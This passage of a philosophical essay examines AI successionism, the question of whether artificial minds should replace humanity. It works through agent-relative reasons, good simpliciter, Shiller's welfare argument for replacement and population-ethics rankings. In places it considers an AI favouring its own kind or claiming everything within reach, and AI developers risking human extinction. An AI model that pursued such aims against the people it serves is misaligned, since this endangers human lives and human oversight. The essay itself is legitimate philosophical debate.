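Derek Parfit introduced the terms "agent-neutral" and "agent-relative" in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). In his usage, a moral theory is agent-neutral if it gives everyone the same aims and agent-relative if it gives different people different aims. Thomas Nagel had already drawn a similar distinction between reasons. His test is whether the general principle behind a reason must refer to the person who has the reason.

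The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* uses the example of phoning a friend to cheer her up. If my reason is that the call would make someone happy, it is agent-neutral, and I would have just as much reason to phone a stranger who would enjoy the call equally. If my reason is that the call would make *my friend* happy, it is agent-relative. The two kinds of principle look like this:

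Agent-neutral: everyone has reason to promote *p*.

Agent-relative: each agent *x* has reason to promote whatever stands in relation *R* to *x*.

In the neutral principle, *p* is the same for everyone, for example that there is as much happiness as possible. In the relative principle, *R* might pick out the happiness of *x*'s children, so that Anna has reason to make her own children happy and Ben has reason to make his happy. The usual examples are utilitarianism for neutral theories and egoism, which tells each person to promote her own welfare, for relative ones.

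A doctor and a lorry driver who share the aim of ending a famine will do different things, but only because they have different skills. Parfit did not count this as agent-relativity. Philosophers also disagree about what the distinction applies to, as Toni Rønnow-Rasmussen (2009) observes in *Normative Reasons and the Agent-neutral/Relative Dichotomy*. Nagel applies it to values as well as to reasons and principles, while Parfit applies it to whole theories. Reasons matter most for succession, because people have to decide what to do about it.

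Nagel originally called neutral reasons "objective" and relative reasons "subjective", which is misleading because a relative reason need not depend on anyone's opinions or desires. If each of us has reason to meet our own biological needs, a diabetic has reason to take his insulin even if he doesn't care about his health. The reason is relative because the need is his, but he can be wrong about whether he has that reason. Conversely, someone might think that everyone should satisfy as many desires as possible, whoever has them. That aim is neutral, although what it requires depends on what people want.

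An agent-neutral theory can still be partial, as it would be if it required everyone on Earth to promote the glory of France. An agent-relative rule also need not favour anyone. Suppose a woman could prevent five thefts by committing one. If her aim is to minimise theft, she should steal, but if her aim is not to steal herself, she shouldn't. Many philosophers interpret the moral rules against stealing and killing in this second, agent-relative way. Someone who does could believe that a galaxy of machines would be better than human civilisation and still think that nobody may kill people to bring it about.

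It also differs from the distinction between good simpliciter and good for someone. Utilitarians think that whatever is good for any person gives everyone a reason to promote it. Conversely, someone could think that all happiness is good simpliciter but that parents have stronger reasons to promote their own children's. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a similar view from Jörg Löschke, who argues that relative reasons can be valid even if all value is neutral, because an agent's perspective affects how strongly a value bears on her. If he is right, a human could accept that the machine galaxy would be better and still have most reason to resist it.

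### The point of view of the universe

Sidgwick gave the classic argument for neutrality in *The Methods of Ethics*. He thought it self-evident that one individual's good is no more important than another's "from the point of view (if I may say so) of the Universe", and evident that a rational being should aim at good in general, not just at part of it. He concluded that each of us should care about anyone else's good as much as our own, unless the other person's good is smaller, or harder for us to know about or achieve.

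This argument doesn't mention species, so a machine's good would count as much as an equal human good. But Sidgwick's point of view of the universe differs from Sutton's. For Sidgwick, a later stage of the universe, such as Sutton's age of designed minds, is better only if it contains more good, by which he meant pleasure.

Sidgwick also admitted that he could not make everyone adopt the universe's point of view. An egoist has to accept that other people's happiness is good from that point of view if he claims that his own is, but not if he claims only that he ought to pursue his own happiness. Sidgwick found the second claim reasonable because the difference between one person and another is real. He was left with a "dualism of practical reason" in which self-interest and benevolence both have authority and sometimes conflict.

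In *Principia Ethica*, Moore argued that egoism contradicts itself because it relies on a confused idea of "my own good". He thought a pleasure could be mine, since it can be in my mind and not in yours, but that its goodness couldn't belong to anyone in particular. If it is good that I have the pleasure, then it is simply good, and everyone else has as much reason as I do to want me to have it. Egoism would therefore imply that each person's happiness is the only good thing there is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that this argument would refute agent-relative conceptions of the good in general. If it succeeds, a human who calls the survival of humanity "our good" has to admit that machines have just as much reason to want it.

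But Moore assumes that people can have reason to pursue something only if it is good simpliciter, and the egoist denies this. The egoist can say that each person has reason to pursue her own happiness without saying that anyone's happiness is the only good. Two chess players each have reason to try to win, and this isn't contradictory even though they can't both succeed.

In 1970 Nagel also argued that people who recognise only relative reasons are guilty of a kind of practical solipsism, because they fail to treat other people as fully real. He gave up the argument after objections from Nicholas Sturgeon. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that he may have given up too soon, but adds that this and many similar attempts are widely thought to have failed.

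### Promises, children and mountains

The case for relative reasons relies mostly on examples. If I promise to help you move house, I have a reason to turn up that a passer-by does not have. Parents seem to owe their children more than they owe other people's. Nagel came to accept that some reasons arise from a person's own projects. In *The View from Nowhere* (1986), he says that badly wanting to climb Kilimanjaro gives him a reason to climb it, but doesn't give other people a reason to get him to the top. A severe headache is different, because anyone who can relieve it has some reason to do so.

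Defenders of neutrality can explain some of these examples by saying that parents should concentrate on their own children because they know them best, and that everyone benefits when people keep promises. But on this explanation, parents would lose their reason to look after their own children as soon as somebody else could do it better. If a machine could make the children slightly happier, the parents should hand them over, provided the improvement outweighed everyone's distress. Few parents would accept that they should look after their children only because they do it best.

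Hardly anyone thinks that all reasons are relative, though. If a stranger is in agony and I can stop it without giving anything up, it seems that I should. The most plausible view seems to be that some reasons are relative and others are not. On that view, the value of the machines' lives would give humans some reason to welcome them, but that reason could be weaker than their reasons to protect their families and projects.

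### Humans for humans, AIs for AIs

If humans have an agent-relative reason to favour humans, it is hard to deny that AIs have the same reason to favour AIs. A principle can be agent-relative and still apply to everyone, as egoism does. Anyone who thinks one agent has a reason must accept that any agent in relevantly similar circumstances has it too. So if every agent has reason to favour its own kind, and AIs are agents with a kind of their own, then AIs have reason to favour other AIs.

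Someone could answer that belonging to the same kind isn't the relation that matters. If shared history or affection matters instead, an AI that had lived with a human family for years might have more reason to help them than to help an unfamiliar AI. AIs also might not care about other AIs, since their designers might train them to care about humans.

Another possible answer is that everyone, AIs included, has reason to promote humanity's survival. This principle names one species, but it is agent-neutral because it gives every agent the same aim. Anyone who defends it has to explain to an AI why humanity is special, which the agent-relative principle doesn't require.

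When two groups each favour their own, both can end up with less of what they want. Parfit called situations like this each-we dilemmas. In one version, each of two parents can either help her own child or give the other parent's child a greater benefit. Humans and AIs could face the same kind of dilemma. Suppose a disaster threatens both, and each group's rescue fleet is closer to the other group. The human fleet can save 100 humans or 300 AIs, and the AI fleet can save 100 AIs or 300 humans. Neither group can influence what the other does.

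| | AI fleet saves AIs | AI fleet saves humans |
|---|---|---|
| Human fleet saves humans | 100 humans, 100 AIs | 400 humans, 0 AIs |
| Human fleet saves AIs | 0 humans, 400 AIs | 300 humans, 300 AIs |

If the humans want to save as many humans as possible, they should use their fleet to save humans, because this saves 100 more of them whatever the AIs do. If the AIs reason in the same way, 100 of each survive, when 300 of each would have survived if each group had rescued the other. Neither group has made a mistake in pursuing its own aim. But if both had wanted to save as many minds as possible, whether human or artificial, they would have rescued each other, and more of each group would have survived.

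Parfit thought this was a serious problem for ordinary morality, because a morality is supposed to be something we can all follow together. He proposed revising it so that people give up favouring their own when everyone's relative aims would be better achieved if they all did so. A binding agreement between the groups would also solve the problem. Either solution would give humans and AIs a reason to cooperate, but wouldn't give humans a reason to make way for AIs. The dilemma arises only if each group has something to offer the other. If the AIs were powerful enough to rescue everyone they cared about without human help, they could favour their own kind without losing anything, and this argument would give them no reason to help us.

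### Preferring one's own kind

Nina Panickssery concedes that it would be hard to justify a definition of moral value that required biological humans. She objects to successionism because she prefers her own kind. She prefers her family to strangers with similar traits, and would not choose to have her relatives killed or sterilised so that smarter, kinder and happier people could replace them. She thinks successionist philosophies deny this preference altogether. The preference is agent-relative, since she doesn't expect other people to prefer her family to their own. But she does expect most people to want humanity to continue, and hopes they will work together to prevent its end.

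Panickssery would accept very gradual improvement in humanity if each generation came from the last and endorsed the next, and she compares this to our evolution from apes. She rejects something more like a story in which chimpanzees raise llamas for meat, and the llamas become clever and virtuous, peacefully sterilise the chimpanzees and take over. The llamas' virtue doesn't make the outcome any more acceptable to her.

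Panickssery describes the preference as hardwired by biology, which may explain why she has it but doesn't justify it. One reader replied that an urge to hurt one's opponents is hardwired too, and that he works hard to resist it. She can answer that most people, on reflection, are glad that they love their families but not that they have violent urges. This answer is less convincing when the preference extends to people we will never meet. Many people who approve of special concern for their children would be ashamed of special concern for their race, and it is not obvious whether special concern for our species is more like the first or the second. Another reader, responding to a different critic of successionism, felt no more attached to humans living 10,000 years from now than to AIs living then.

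A more serious objection is that the same permission extends to the people who build successors. The 2026 blog posts that distinguished control successionism from experiential successionism recommend "territoriality", the view that people may defend their own part of the universe without proving that their survival is objectively best. A reader pointed out that the founders of AI companies could defend their businesses and worldviews in the same way, and that an AI could then claim everything within reach. A couple might also come to know a compassionate and poetic AI and want it as their heir instead of a child. If Panickssery may favour her descendants just because she prefers them, the couple may favour their AI heir for the same reason.

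This objection shows that relative reasons can't settle the conflict alone, but not that the builders may do whatever they like. Having a reason to want something doesn't entitle them to impose it on others. A couple who choose an artificial heir leave their neighbours free to have children, but someone who replaces humanity does not. To explain why this matters, Panickssery would need a rule about how people with different aims should treat one another, for example that nobody may end other people's lives or family lines without their consent. The rule would have to bind everyone, including AIs. The reader also observed that humans could lose power gradually without anyone violating their rights, and the rule would not prevent that. But people who wanted humanity to keep its power would still have a reason to vote, bargain and organise against losing it.

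### Better for whom?

A successionist might reply that this is all about what people want or have reason to do, and that the AI world could still be better without qualification. Philosophers who deny that anything is good in that way would reject this reply. Geach argued, partly against Moore, that things are good only as members of a kind. According to Pigden, in *Geach on 'Good'*, Geach wanted to establish that Moore's use of the word, with no kind in view, was senseless. Almotahari and Hosein (2014) explain that, for Geach and Thomson, if nothing is "just plain good", nobody can even state consequentialism, the view that what we should do depends on how good the results would be.

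The successionist could try to satisfy Geach by saying that the AI world would be a better *world*, but adding that noun doesn't help much, since a world isn't for anything. We can recognise a good knife because we know what knives are for, and a good tennis player because we know what players are trying to do. Thomson thinks we have no comparable way to find out whether something is good simpliciter.

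In *Against Absolute Goodness*, Richard Kraut accepts that it makes sense to call something good simpliciter, but denies that anything is. One of his arguments is about double counting. If smoking will cause you pain, that is bad for you and gives you a reason to stop. If I add that your pain would also be bad simpliciter, I don't seem to have given you another reason. Kraut thinks the best explanation is that being good or bad simpliciter never gives anyone a reason. On his view, once we know how good the machines' lives would be for the machines, the claim that those lives would also be good simpliciter gives us no further reason to create them.

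Korsgaard argues in *Fellow Creatures* (2018) that everything good is good for some creature. Things matter because they matter to someone, so there is no standpoint outside all creatures from which to decide which of them matter most. She uses this to reject the argument that people may eat animals because humans are more important. Each creature's life, whether a human's or a cow's, is more important to that creature. By the same reasoning, a superintelligent machine could not be more important than we are in an absolute sense.

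If Korsgaard is right, anyone who says the AI world would be better has to say for whom. It would be worse for the people who died or lost what they cared about, and it might be good for the AIs, if anything can be good for them. But there would be no fact about which world was better overall, so the successionist's claim would fail.

The thesis doesn't favour humanity, because if it rules out the claim that the AI world would be better, full stop, it also rules out the claim that human extinction would be a tragedy, full stop. It also seems to imply that a universe that never contains a single creature is no worse than one full of flourishing people. Life in the full universe is good for the people who live there, but the empty universe isn't bad for anyone, because there is nobody in it. Most people find this conclusion very hard to believe, and those who hold a person-affecting view face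 a similar problem when they rank populations.

Defenders of Korsgaard's thesis can say that an empty future would be bad for us because we want life to continue. That desire gives us a reason to prevent such a future, but the reply seems to get the explanation backwards. People usually want life to continue because they think its end would be bad, and not only because it would disappoint them. The reply also does not apply to a universe that was empty from the start, since nobody in it would ever have wanted anything.

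### Good, full stop

Cosker-Rowland's *In defence of good simpliciter* (2015) is the most thorough reply to these sceptics. Ordinary people seem to call things good without meaning that those things benefit anyone. For example, they say it is good that the United Kingdom pardoned Alan Turing, although he had been dead for decades. Some also think it is good to punish a terrible crime even if the punishment helps nobody. They may be wrong, but they don't seem to be talking nonsense, and it would be arbitrary to dismiss their view without an argument.

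Cosker-Rowland answers Thomson by pointing out that people disagree just as much about what makes a good person or a good film. If disagreement showed that we had no grasp of a standard, we would have no grasp of what it is to be a good person either. The reply seems right, though it doesn't tell us how to judge a world.

The reply to Kraut is that your reason to stop smoking is the pain itself. Calling the pain bad for you, or bad simpliciter, refers to that same reason in different words. Parfit made a similar point about a medicine that is the safest, the most effective and the best. Being the best isn't a third reason to take it, but it doesn't follow that no medicine is best. Kraut's argument would also rule out "bad for you", which adds nothing to the pain either, and Kraut doesn't want to give up the idea that things can be bad for people.

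Cosker-Rowland also offers an example in which goodness simpliciter seems to make a difference. Suppose that saving the rainforest would benefit only one person, an evil man whom nobody cares about. We would still seem to have reason to hope that it survives. This example is less persuasive than the reply about pain, because rainforests are full of animals, and it is hard to set aside the fact that the forest is good for them. If we imagine a forest with no animals and no visitors, the case is like Moore's beautiful world that nobody sees, and Moore changed his mind about that world.

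If this defence succeeds, the claim that the AI world would be better, full stop, makes sense and could be true. On Cosker-Rowland's account, everyone has reason to respond positively to what is good simpliciter, whereas what is good for a particular being gives reasons at least to those who care about that being. Humans who cared nothing for AIs would therefore have some reason to be glad of a good AI world, though perhaps not enough to give up their own. But the defence doesn't show that any particular thing is good simpliciter. In the second half of his book, Kraut argues that candidates such as pleasure, love and beauty are not. Cosker-Rowland leaves those arguments aside, and a successionist would have to answer them.

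### Moral realism and subjectivism

People can favour succession or side with humanity whether or not they believe there are moral facts. Moral realists believe that there are, and that these facts don't depend on what anyone thinks or wants, while subjectivists believe that what is good depends on somebody's attitudes. Realists don't have to favour succession, because they can think some partiality is objectively right, such as parents favouring their own children. Ross was a realist, and he believed that promises and past kindnesses create special duties to particular people.

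Machines much cleverer than us might discover the moral facts and act on them, as a realist might hope, but one of those facts might be that they ought to leave us alone. They might also discover nothing. A standard objection to realism is that nobody can explain how we would detect moral facts, and the ability to reach goals across many environments doesn't obviously include the ability to detect them. Joe Carlsmith, writing about C. S. Lewis's *The Abolition of Man*, doubts realism but takes it seriously enough to want us to end up able to notice moral facts if there are any. This seems a good reason for a realist successionist not to give the future to minds that may be unable to notice them.

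Subjectivism doesn't settle the matter either, because people's attitudes differ. Panickssery wants humanity to continue, while Faggella wants it to create a worthy successor. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a version of subjectivism called appraiser-relativism, on which the truth of a moral judgement can vary with the person who makes it. "The AI world would be better" might then be true when Faggella says it and false when Panickssery does. Agent-relativity is different, because if AIs have an agent-relative reason to favour AIs, the claim that they have it is true whether a human or an AI makes it.

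A subjectivist can even believe that the AI world would be good simpliciter. Cosker-Rowland distinguishes the features that make something good from the explanation of why they make it good. Imagine two hedonists, who both think that only pleasure makes a world good. One is a realist and thinks this is true whatever anyone's attitudes are. The other thinks it is true because we would all judge it true if we were ideally rational. They disagree about metaethics, but if the machines would have more pleasure than humans, both will think the machines' world is better.

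Lewis feared that people who stopped believing in objective values and gained the power to decide what later generations would value would be tyrants. Someone might use this to argue that subjectivists have no right to insist on a future shaped by human values. Sutton similarly complains that it is arrogant to prefer human goals. Carlsmith replies that choosing who will exist is different from changing the values of someone who already does. If you create Bob, who loves joy and would be glad to exist, instead of Alice, who wants only paperclips, you haven't enslaved Bob, because he will act freely on his own values. But if Alice already existed, breaking into her house while she slept and altering her brain would be different.

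If Carlsmith is right, trying to create AIs that care about humanity doesn't make people tyrants, even if there are no objective values. Faggella could use the same argument to defend creating AIs that care about something else. But it wouldn't justify replacing people who already exist, since they have their own values and most of them presumably don't want to be replaced.

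## The welfare argument for replacing humanity

Artificial minds could replace humanity without anyone killing or coercing existing people. Each generation could have fewer children than the one before and spend more of its resources creating artificial beings, until no humans were left. Derek Shiller, in *In Defense of Artificial Replacement* (2017), argues that we should do this if the artificial beings would have much better lives than ours. His argument is about welfare, so it doesn't depend on the universe's history having a direction or on intelligence having special value.

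### Shiller's argument

The argument has four premises:

1. We will be able to create artificial minds that resemble natural minds in every morally relevant way we wish, including consciousness, emotion, creativity and the capacity for relationships.
2. It will be comparatively easy to create them without the vices and weaknesses of human beings.
3. We should greatly improve the welfare of future generations when we can do so at a comparatively low cost to ourselves, even if this changes who will exist.
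4. Resources are finite, and artificial beings could use them to live good lives more efficiently than humans can.

Shiller imagines beings who fall in love, write novels about self-doubt and enjoy the beauty of theorems. Humans, by contrast, grow old, want things they can't have and treat one another cruelly. Evolution gave us our traits because they helped our ancestors survive, not because they made anyone happy. Shiller concludes that once we can design such beings, we should engineer our own extinction and give them the resources that later humans would have used.

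Shiller limits his conclusion. He does not want anyone to force replacement on people who oppose it, and he isn't recommending suicide. The last humans would live in relative comfort, with one another and their artificial descendants for company. He allows that people may have a right to bear natural children. He also leaves open whether replacement is a duty, claiming only that it is "the good and decent thing for us to do as a species". In a footnote, he suggests that a stronger thesis is about as plausible, namely that we should also replace all the animals, whose lives are often desperate.

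One of the three objections Shiller answers is that hardship and imperfection make our lives better, since an achievement may be worth little if it was never difficult. He agrees that good lives contain obstacles, but thinks it very unlikely that the ones we face happen to be the best ones. Parents don't teach their children to mismanage money so that they will value solvency more later. If artificial beings would benefit from being mortal or from failing at romance, their designers could make that part of their lives.

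Another objection is that we could improve human beings instead. Shiller replies that it will probably be easier to start from scratch than to repair bodies and minds that nobody designed for repair, and that even perfected humans would need food and space. The second point assumes they would keep their bodies. Mogensen (2023), in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, imagines a future without human organisms but with billions of emulated minds, originally copied from human brains, whose psychology is much like ours. He suggests these people would be human in some meaningful sense. They might need no more resources than Shiller's artificial beings if they ran on the same hardware.

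The last objection is that humans add to the world's diversity, as pandas and blue whales do. Shiller replies that artificial beings could be far more varied than we are, and that it may be unfair to create worse-off beings just to increase variety. He also says we could keep a token number of humans in small communities, which is a large concession because he recommends extinction.

Shiller acknowledges that readers may treat the argument as a reductio, rejecting one of its premises because they find the conclusion unacceptable. He thinks the most natural ways to do this are to deny that we can create artificial minds or know that we have, to claim that something about us is irreplaceable, or to deny that we owe much to future generations. He warns readers not to reject the conclusion merely out of attachment to their own kind.

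### Whether the artificial lives would be good

If the machines were not conscious, they might have no welfare at all, and replacing humanity with them would sacrifice human lives without creating any welfare in return. The argument could also fail if they were conscious. Shiller assumes that we could choose their traits, but that doesn't mean anyone would choose the traits that were best for them.

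Mogensen describes the economist Robin Hanson's prediction of an economy made up mainly of emulated human minds. Because these minds are easy to copy, much of the work would fall to copies that exist for minutes or hours, finish one task and end. Hanson expects strong selection for minds that accept this. Evolution shaped us for survival rather than welfare, and competition between firms could similarly shape artificial minds for output. Shiller can reply that he recommends replacement only by beings whose lives would be much better than ours. This limits his thesis, which gives no support to a succession that happens by default.

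Conklin (2023) argues that we are obliged not to create "superbeneficiaries", beings whose interests exceed ours in quality or quantity, because they would endanger both humanity and themselves. Shiller rules out this danger by assuming that we can build beings who are wise, caring and respectful. That assumption is fair in an argument about what would be worth doing if we could, but people deciding whether to build such beings can't rely on it.

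### Changing who exists

Suppose we can either conserve our resources or use them up. The decision will affect whom people meet and when they have children, so after a few generations entirely different people will exist. If we use up the resources, the people of 2300 will have harder lives than the people who would have existed otherwise. But we won't have made them worse off, because they would never have been born if we had conserved the resources. Most people still think that using up the resources would be wrong, and the difficulty of explaining why is called the non-identity problem.

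Shiller starts from this judgement. He formulates a principle against benefiting ourselves by doing far greater harm to future generations, whoever they turn out to be, and argues that anyone who accepts it should also accept a principle in favour of helping them. If our choice determines who exists, we can't raise or lower any particular person's welfare. We can only bring about one group with more welfare or another group with less, so a reason to avoid the lower level seems to be a reason to choose the higher one, even if harming is ordinarily worse than failing to help. He adds that most large policies do both good and harm in the distant future, so if only the harm counted, we could hardly do anything.

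These are good arguments for giving some weight to future benefits, but they don't show how far the principle extends. Shiller deliberately doesn't explain why we have obligations to future people, and different explanations have different implications. Perhaps using up the resources is wrong because the people who exist would have worse lives than others who might have existed in their place. That explanation favours happy artificial beings over less happy humans. But it might instead be wrong because each generation should pass on what it inherited in good condition, which is a reason to look after the world for our successors but not to choose different ones.

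Shiller also appeals to Julian Savulescu's principle that parents should select, from the children they could have, the one who can expect the best life. But if a couple learned that a child from a stranger's embryo would probably be happier than any child of their own, few people would think this gave them much reason to use the stranger's embryo. If the couple's wish for a child of their own can outweigh some loss of welfare, a wish for the next generation to be human might too, although Shiller would call that wish a bias.

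### Comparing the two worlds

The argument depends on population axiology, the rule for ranking worlds that differ in who exists and how many. For example, suppose there are 100 billion units of resources. A human life uses 10 units and has a welfare of 50, on a scale where a life at zero is neither worth living nor worth avoiding. An artificial life uses 1 unit and has a welfare of 80.

If *w* stands for one individual's welfare and *n* for the number of individuals, three common rules are:

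Total: the sum of *w* for everyone

Average: the sum of *w* for everyone, divided by *n*

Critical-level: the sum of (*w* − *c*) for everyone, where *c* is the level a life must exceed for its addition to improve the world

Except for the averages, the figures below are in billions.

| World | Humans | Artificial beings | Total | Average | Critical level 60 | Critical level 90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
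| All human | 10 | 0 | 500 | 50 | −100 | −400 |
| All artificial | 0 | 100 | 8,000 | 80 | 2,000 | −1,000 |
| 1 billion humans kept | 1 | 90 | 7,250 | 79.7 | 1,790 | −940 |
| 10 million humans kept | 0.01 | 99.9 | 7,992.5 | 80.0 | 1,997.9 | −999.4 |

On the total rule, the artificial world is 16 times as good as the human one, mostly because its population is larger. Replacing ten billion humans with ten billion artificial beings would add only 300 billion. The other 7,200 billion comes from the 90 billion extra beings who could live on the same resources.

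The total rule would therefore favour replacement even if the artificial beings had much worse lives than ours. If 100 billion of them had a welfare of 6 each, their total would be 600 billion, still more than the human total. This is a version of what Parfit called the repugnant conclusion, that a large enough population with lives barely worth living is better than a population of very happy people. He imagined lives with no suffering and nothing good in them except "muzak and potatoes". Shiller doesn't need this conclusion, because he recommends replacement only by beings with significantly better lives. But Budolfson and Spears (2022), in *Does the Repugnant Conclusion Have Important Implications for Axiology*, observe that, according to formal proofs, any theory that avoids the repugnant conclusion must give up some other attractive principle.

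The total rule can also recommend enormous risks. Suppose we must choose between a safe human future and a gamble that leads either to the artificial world or to no future at all. To maximise expected total welfare, we should take the gamble if its chance of success is above 6.25%, since 6.25% of 8,000 billion is 500 billion. *Suicidal Compassion* (2026), a guest commentary in AI Frontiers, claims that many AI developers lean towards utilitarianism and might risk human extinction for the sake of blissful AIs.

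The average rule avoids the repugnant conclusion and still ranks the artificial world higher, by 80 to 50, but it has strange implications of its own. In one of Parfit's cases, most people are in torment, and under the average rule it would be better for them to have children who would suffer slightly less. If the average includes past lives, as it presumably should, whether we should replace humanity could also depend on how happy the ancient Egyptians were.

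On the critical-level rule, the artificial world is better than the human world unless the critical level is above about 83. Above that, the human world is better only because it is smaller. At a level of 90, for example, every life in both worlds makes things worse, and the human world has fewer lives. An empty world, with a value of zero, would be better than either, and no critical level makes the human world the best of the three. A level of 90 is also very hard to believe, because it implies that we make the world worse by adding people whose lives are much better than ours. Philosophers usually want a positive critical level to avoid the repugnant conclusion, which only requires a level high enough to exclude lives that are barely worth living.

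Hong (2024), in *Group prioritarianism*, claims that if AI could enjoy far more well-being than humans per unit of resources, every existing rule that ranks worlds by welfare alone would favour giving everything to the AI. Even a rule that subtracts a critical level of 90 from each life's welfare would favour the artificial world if each artificial life had a welfare of 100. Hong's alternative takes the idea that benefits matter more when they go to the worse off and applies it to groups. For example, if we add the square roots of each group's total welfare, so that each further gain to a group counts for less, the best division of resources would support about 590 million humans and 94 billion artificial beings.

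A rule of this kind leaves room for humanity, but someone has to decide what counts as a group. If the artificial beings came in a thousand varieties and each counted as a group, the human share would be tiny. If humans and machines counted together as one group of minds, there would be no reason to reserve a share for humans.

Person-affecting views give a different answer. On these views, nobody suffers a loss if human lives never begin because people have fewer children, or if we never create the artificial beings. Neither the 8,000 billion nor the 500 billion then gives us a reason to act, and only the effects on people who will exist whatever we decide matter. If they would hate to see humanity dwindle, replacement would be worse. This is a simple way to resist Shiller's argument, but it also makes it hard to object to using up the world's resources, since on the same view that would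 not be worse for the people of 2300.

### Whether the cost is low

Shiller's beneficence principle applies only if the loss to us is "comparatively low". Suppose ten billion people, each with a welfare of 50, are alive when the choice arises, and replacement would lower each person's welfare by 40. Their total loss would be 400 billion, about 5% of the 7,500 billion gained. That is low compared with the gain, but people who had lost four fifths of their welfare would not consider it low. Shiller clearly doesn't intend this, since he wants the last humans to be comfortable. To rule it out, the principle needs a limit on how much we must give up, however large the benefit to others.

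It is also unclear who "we" are. If the word refers to humanity, humanity loses its entire future. If it refers to people now alive, they lose their grandchildren and whatever else they care about that depends on later humans. Toby Handfield argues that attachments and projects like these, held by the last few generations, provide the main reasons to prolong the species. He expects our descendants to face a conflict, perhaps a tragic one, between these reasons and an impartial duty to end the species.

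Artificial successors could carry on some of these projects, such as finishing a proof or keeping a language alive. But someone who spends her life looking for a cure for malaria wants people to be free of the disease, and she would get little satisfaction from a world that had no malaria only because it had no people. Parents who hope for grandchildren might or might not come to love an artificial grandchild. Since Shiller rules out forcing replacement on anyone, the loss would be small only if most people came to want the change, and at present most seem not to.

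### Adding machines and removing humans

Even on the total rule, the case for creating artificial beings is much stronger than the case for removing humans. Removing humans would increase the total only because they use resources that artificial beings could use better. If humans lived on resources that were useless to machines, their lives would add to the total.

Keeping a billion humans reduces the total by 9.4%, from 8,000 billion to 7,250 billion. Keeping ten million reduces it by only 0.09%. So almost all of the gain comes before the last humans disappear, and the reasons for the final step to extinction are comparatively weak. If the machines had a thousand times as many resources, as they might if they settled other planets, keeping all ten billion humans would also lower the total by only 0.09%.

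A strict defender of the total rule would still take the final step, because 0.09% of the artificial total equals the welfare of nearly 94 million artificial lives. But few people accept a rule under which nothing else can outweigh a small gain in welfare. Shiller doesn't seem to either, since he allows us to keep a token number of humans for diversity. His argument therefore supports a much smaller human population better than it supports extinction.

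The average rule is less favorable to humans. In the artificial world, where the average is 80, a human with a welfare of 50 lowers the average even if she uses no resources. Her existence also makes the world worse under the critical-level rule if the level is 60, because her welfare is below it. Under both rules, people living contentedly on an island that no machine wanted would still make the world worse. Some people may accept this, but it seems more like a reason to doubt the rules.

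The total is also 8,000 billion whether the ten billion humans were never born or died to make room. Shiller's restriction to voluntary and gradual replacement depends on a separate premise, that existing people have claims that possible people do not. How far those claims extend matters to anyone who thinks people are more than containers of welfare.

### Making people happy and making happy people

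Johann Frick's view might discount the 90 billion extra beings without permitting us to use up the world's resources. *Making people happy, not making happy people* (Frick 2014) defends the procreation asymmetry, the claim that we have strong reason not to create a life worse than non-existence, but no reason to create a life merely because it would be worth living. *Conditional reasons and the procreation asymmetry* (Frick 2020) argues that philosophers have failed to reconcile the asymmetry with the non-identity problem because they assume that well-being is something to promote. On Frick's account, our reasons to give people well-being are conditional on their existence.

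He compares procreation to promising. Anyone who makes a promise has reason to keep it, but nobody has reason to make promises just to keep them. Similarly, we have reason to ensure that if someone exists, she is happy. We comply with this reason equally well by creating a happy person or by creating nobody. We fail to comply if we create someone miserable.

If Frick is right, the happiness that extra artificial beings would enjoy gives nobody a reason to fill the world with them. But his view may not fully answer Shiller's argument. To explain why we should not use up the world's resources, Frick has to say that if we are going to have successors, we should prefer those who will fare better. People who are going to create a next generation of some kind might then have a reason to prefer ten billion artificial beings at 80 to ten billion humans at 50. The gain from these better lives would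 be 300 billion, which is only 4% of the original 7,500 billion and easier for people's other reasons to outweigh.

Bykvist and Campbell (2025), in *Frick's Defence of the Procreation Asymmetry*, find Frick's account more plausible than earlier ones but still criticize it. *Against conditional beneficence* argues that Frick conflates different distinctions. A reason can be directed at an individual, and concern what is good for her, without being conditional on her existence. Parents who have a child partly so that she can enjoy life seem to be thinking of her and not just of total happiness. That seems right, so Frick can't derive the asymmetry merely from the idea that morality is about people.

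The asymmetry is usually accompanied by the claim that adding a good life makes the world neither better nor worse. That claim also faces a difficulty, which Mogensen illustrates with a case based on an argument by John Broome. In world A, Afryea lives alone with a welfare of 5. In world B, she still has 5, and Beom-seok also exists, with a welfare of 1. In world C, both have 4. If adding a good life is neutral, B is not worse than A. C is better than B because it contains more welfare and shares it equally. So C can't be worse than A, even though Afryea is worse off in C and the only other change is the supposedly neutral addition of Beom-seok. Broome calls this neutrality "greedy" because it can cancel out bad things.

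This matters for replacement because Beom-seok could be a machine. If creating happy machines is neutral, then by the same reasoning, a world in which humans give up something and happy machines exist need not be worse than a world of humans alone. So the neutrality of creating happy machines does not establish that humans should give up nothing for them.

Greedy neutrality can cancel out good things too. Suppose that in world A, Afryea lives alone with a welfare of 5. A world in which she and Beom-seok both have 5 is not better than world A. A world in which Afryea has 6 and Beom-seok has 1 is worse than the one in which both have 5, so it is not better than world A either, even though Afryea gains. This is awkward for people who, like Frick, think happy future lives are neutral but want humanity to continue for some other reason. The neutral lives might cancel whatever good they see in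 its survival.

### Arguments for extinction without successors

Shiller thinks humanity should end because something better could take its place. Other arguments imply that extinction could be good even if nothing replaced us. In *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction*, Torres (2025) calls people who accept such a conclusion pro-extinctionists. They disagree with people who hold "further-loss" views, who think extinction would be bad partly because of what the world would lose. They also disagree with people who hold "equivalence" views, who think extinction is bad only if the way it happens is bad.

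Concern for animals motivates many of the doubts about human survival. In 2007, American farms produced nearly nine billion chickens for meat, most of which lived only four to eight weeks. The number of wild land vertebrates has fallen by an average of 28% in forty years. But Mogensen notes that if hunger, disease and predators make most wild lives not worth living, this decline may reduce suffering and so count in favor of human survival. People might also end factory farming one day, as they have prohibited slavery almost everywhere.

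Negative utilitarians want to minimise suffering and give no weight to happiness. R. N. Smart objected in 1958 that they would have to welcome a weapon that killed everyone painlessly. Few philosophers accept negative utilitarianism now, but some think the procreation asymmetry has a similar implication. According to the asymmetry, the misery people would suffer counts against creating them, but the happiness they would enjoy doesn't count in favour. Since a few of the billions of future people will be miserable, it seems better not to create future generations at all.

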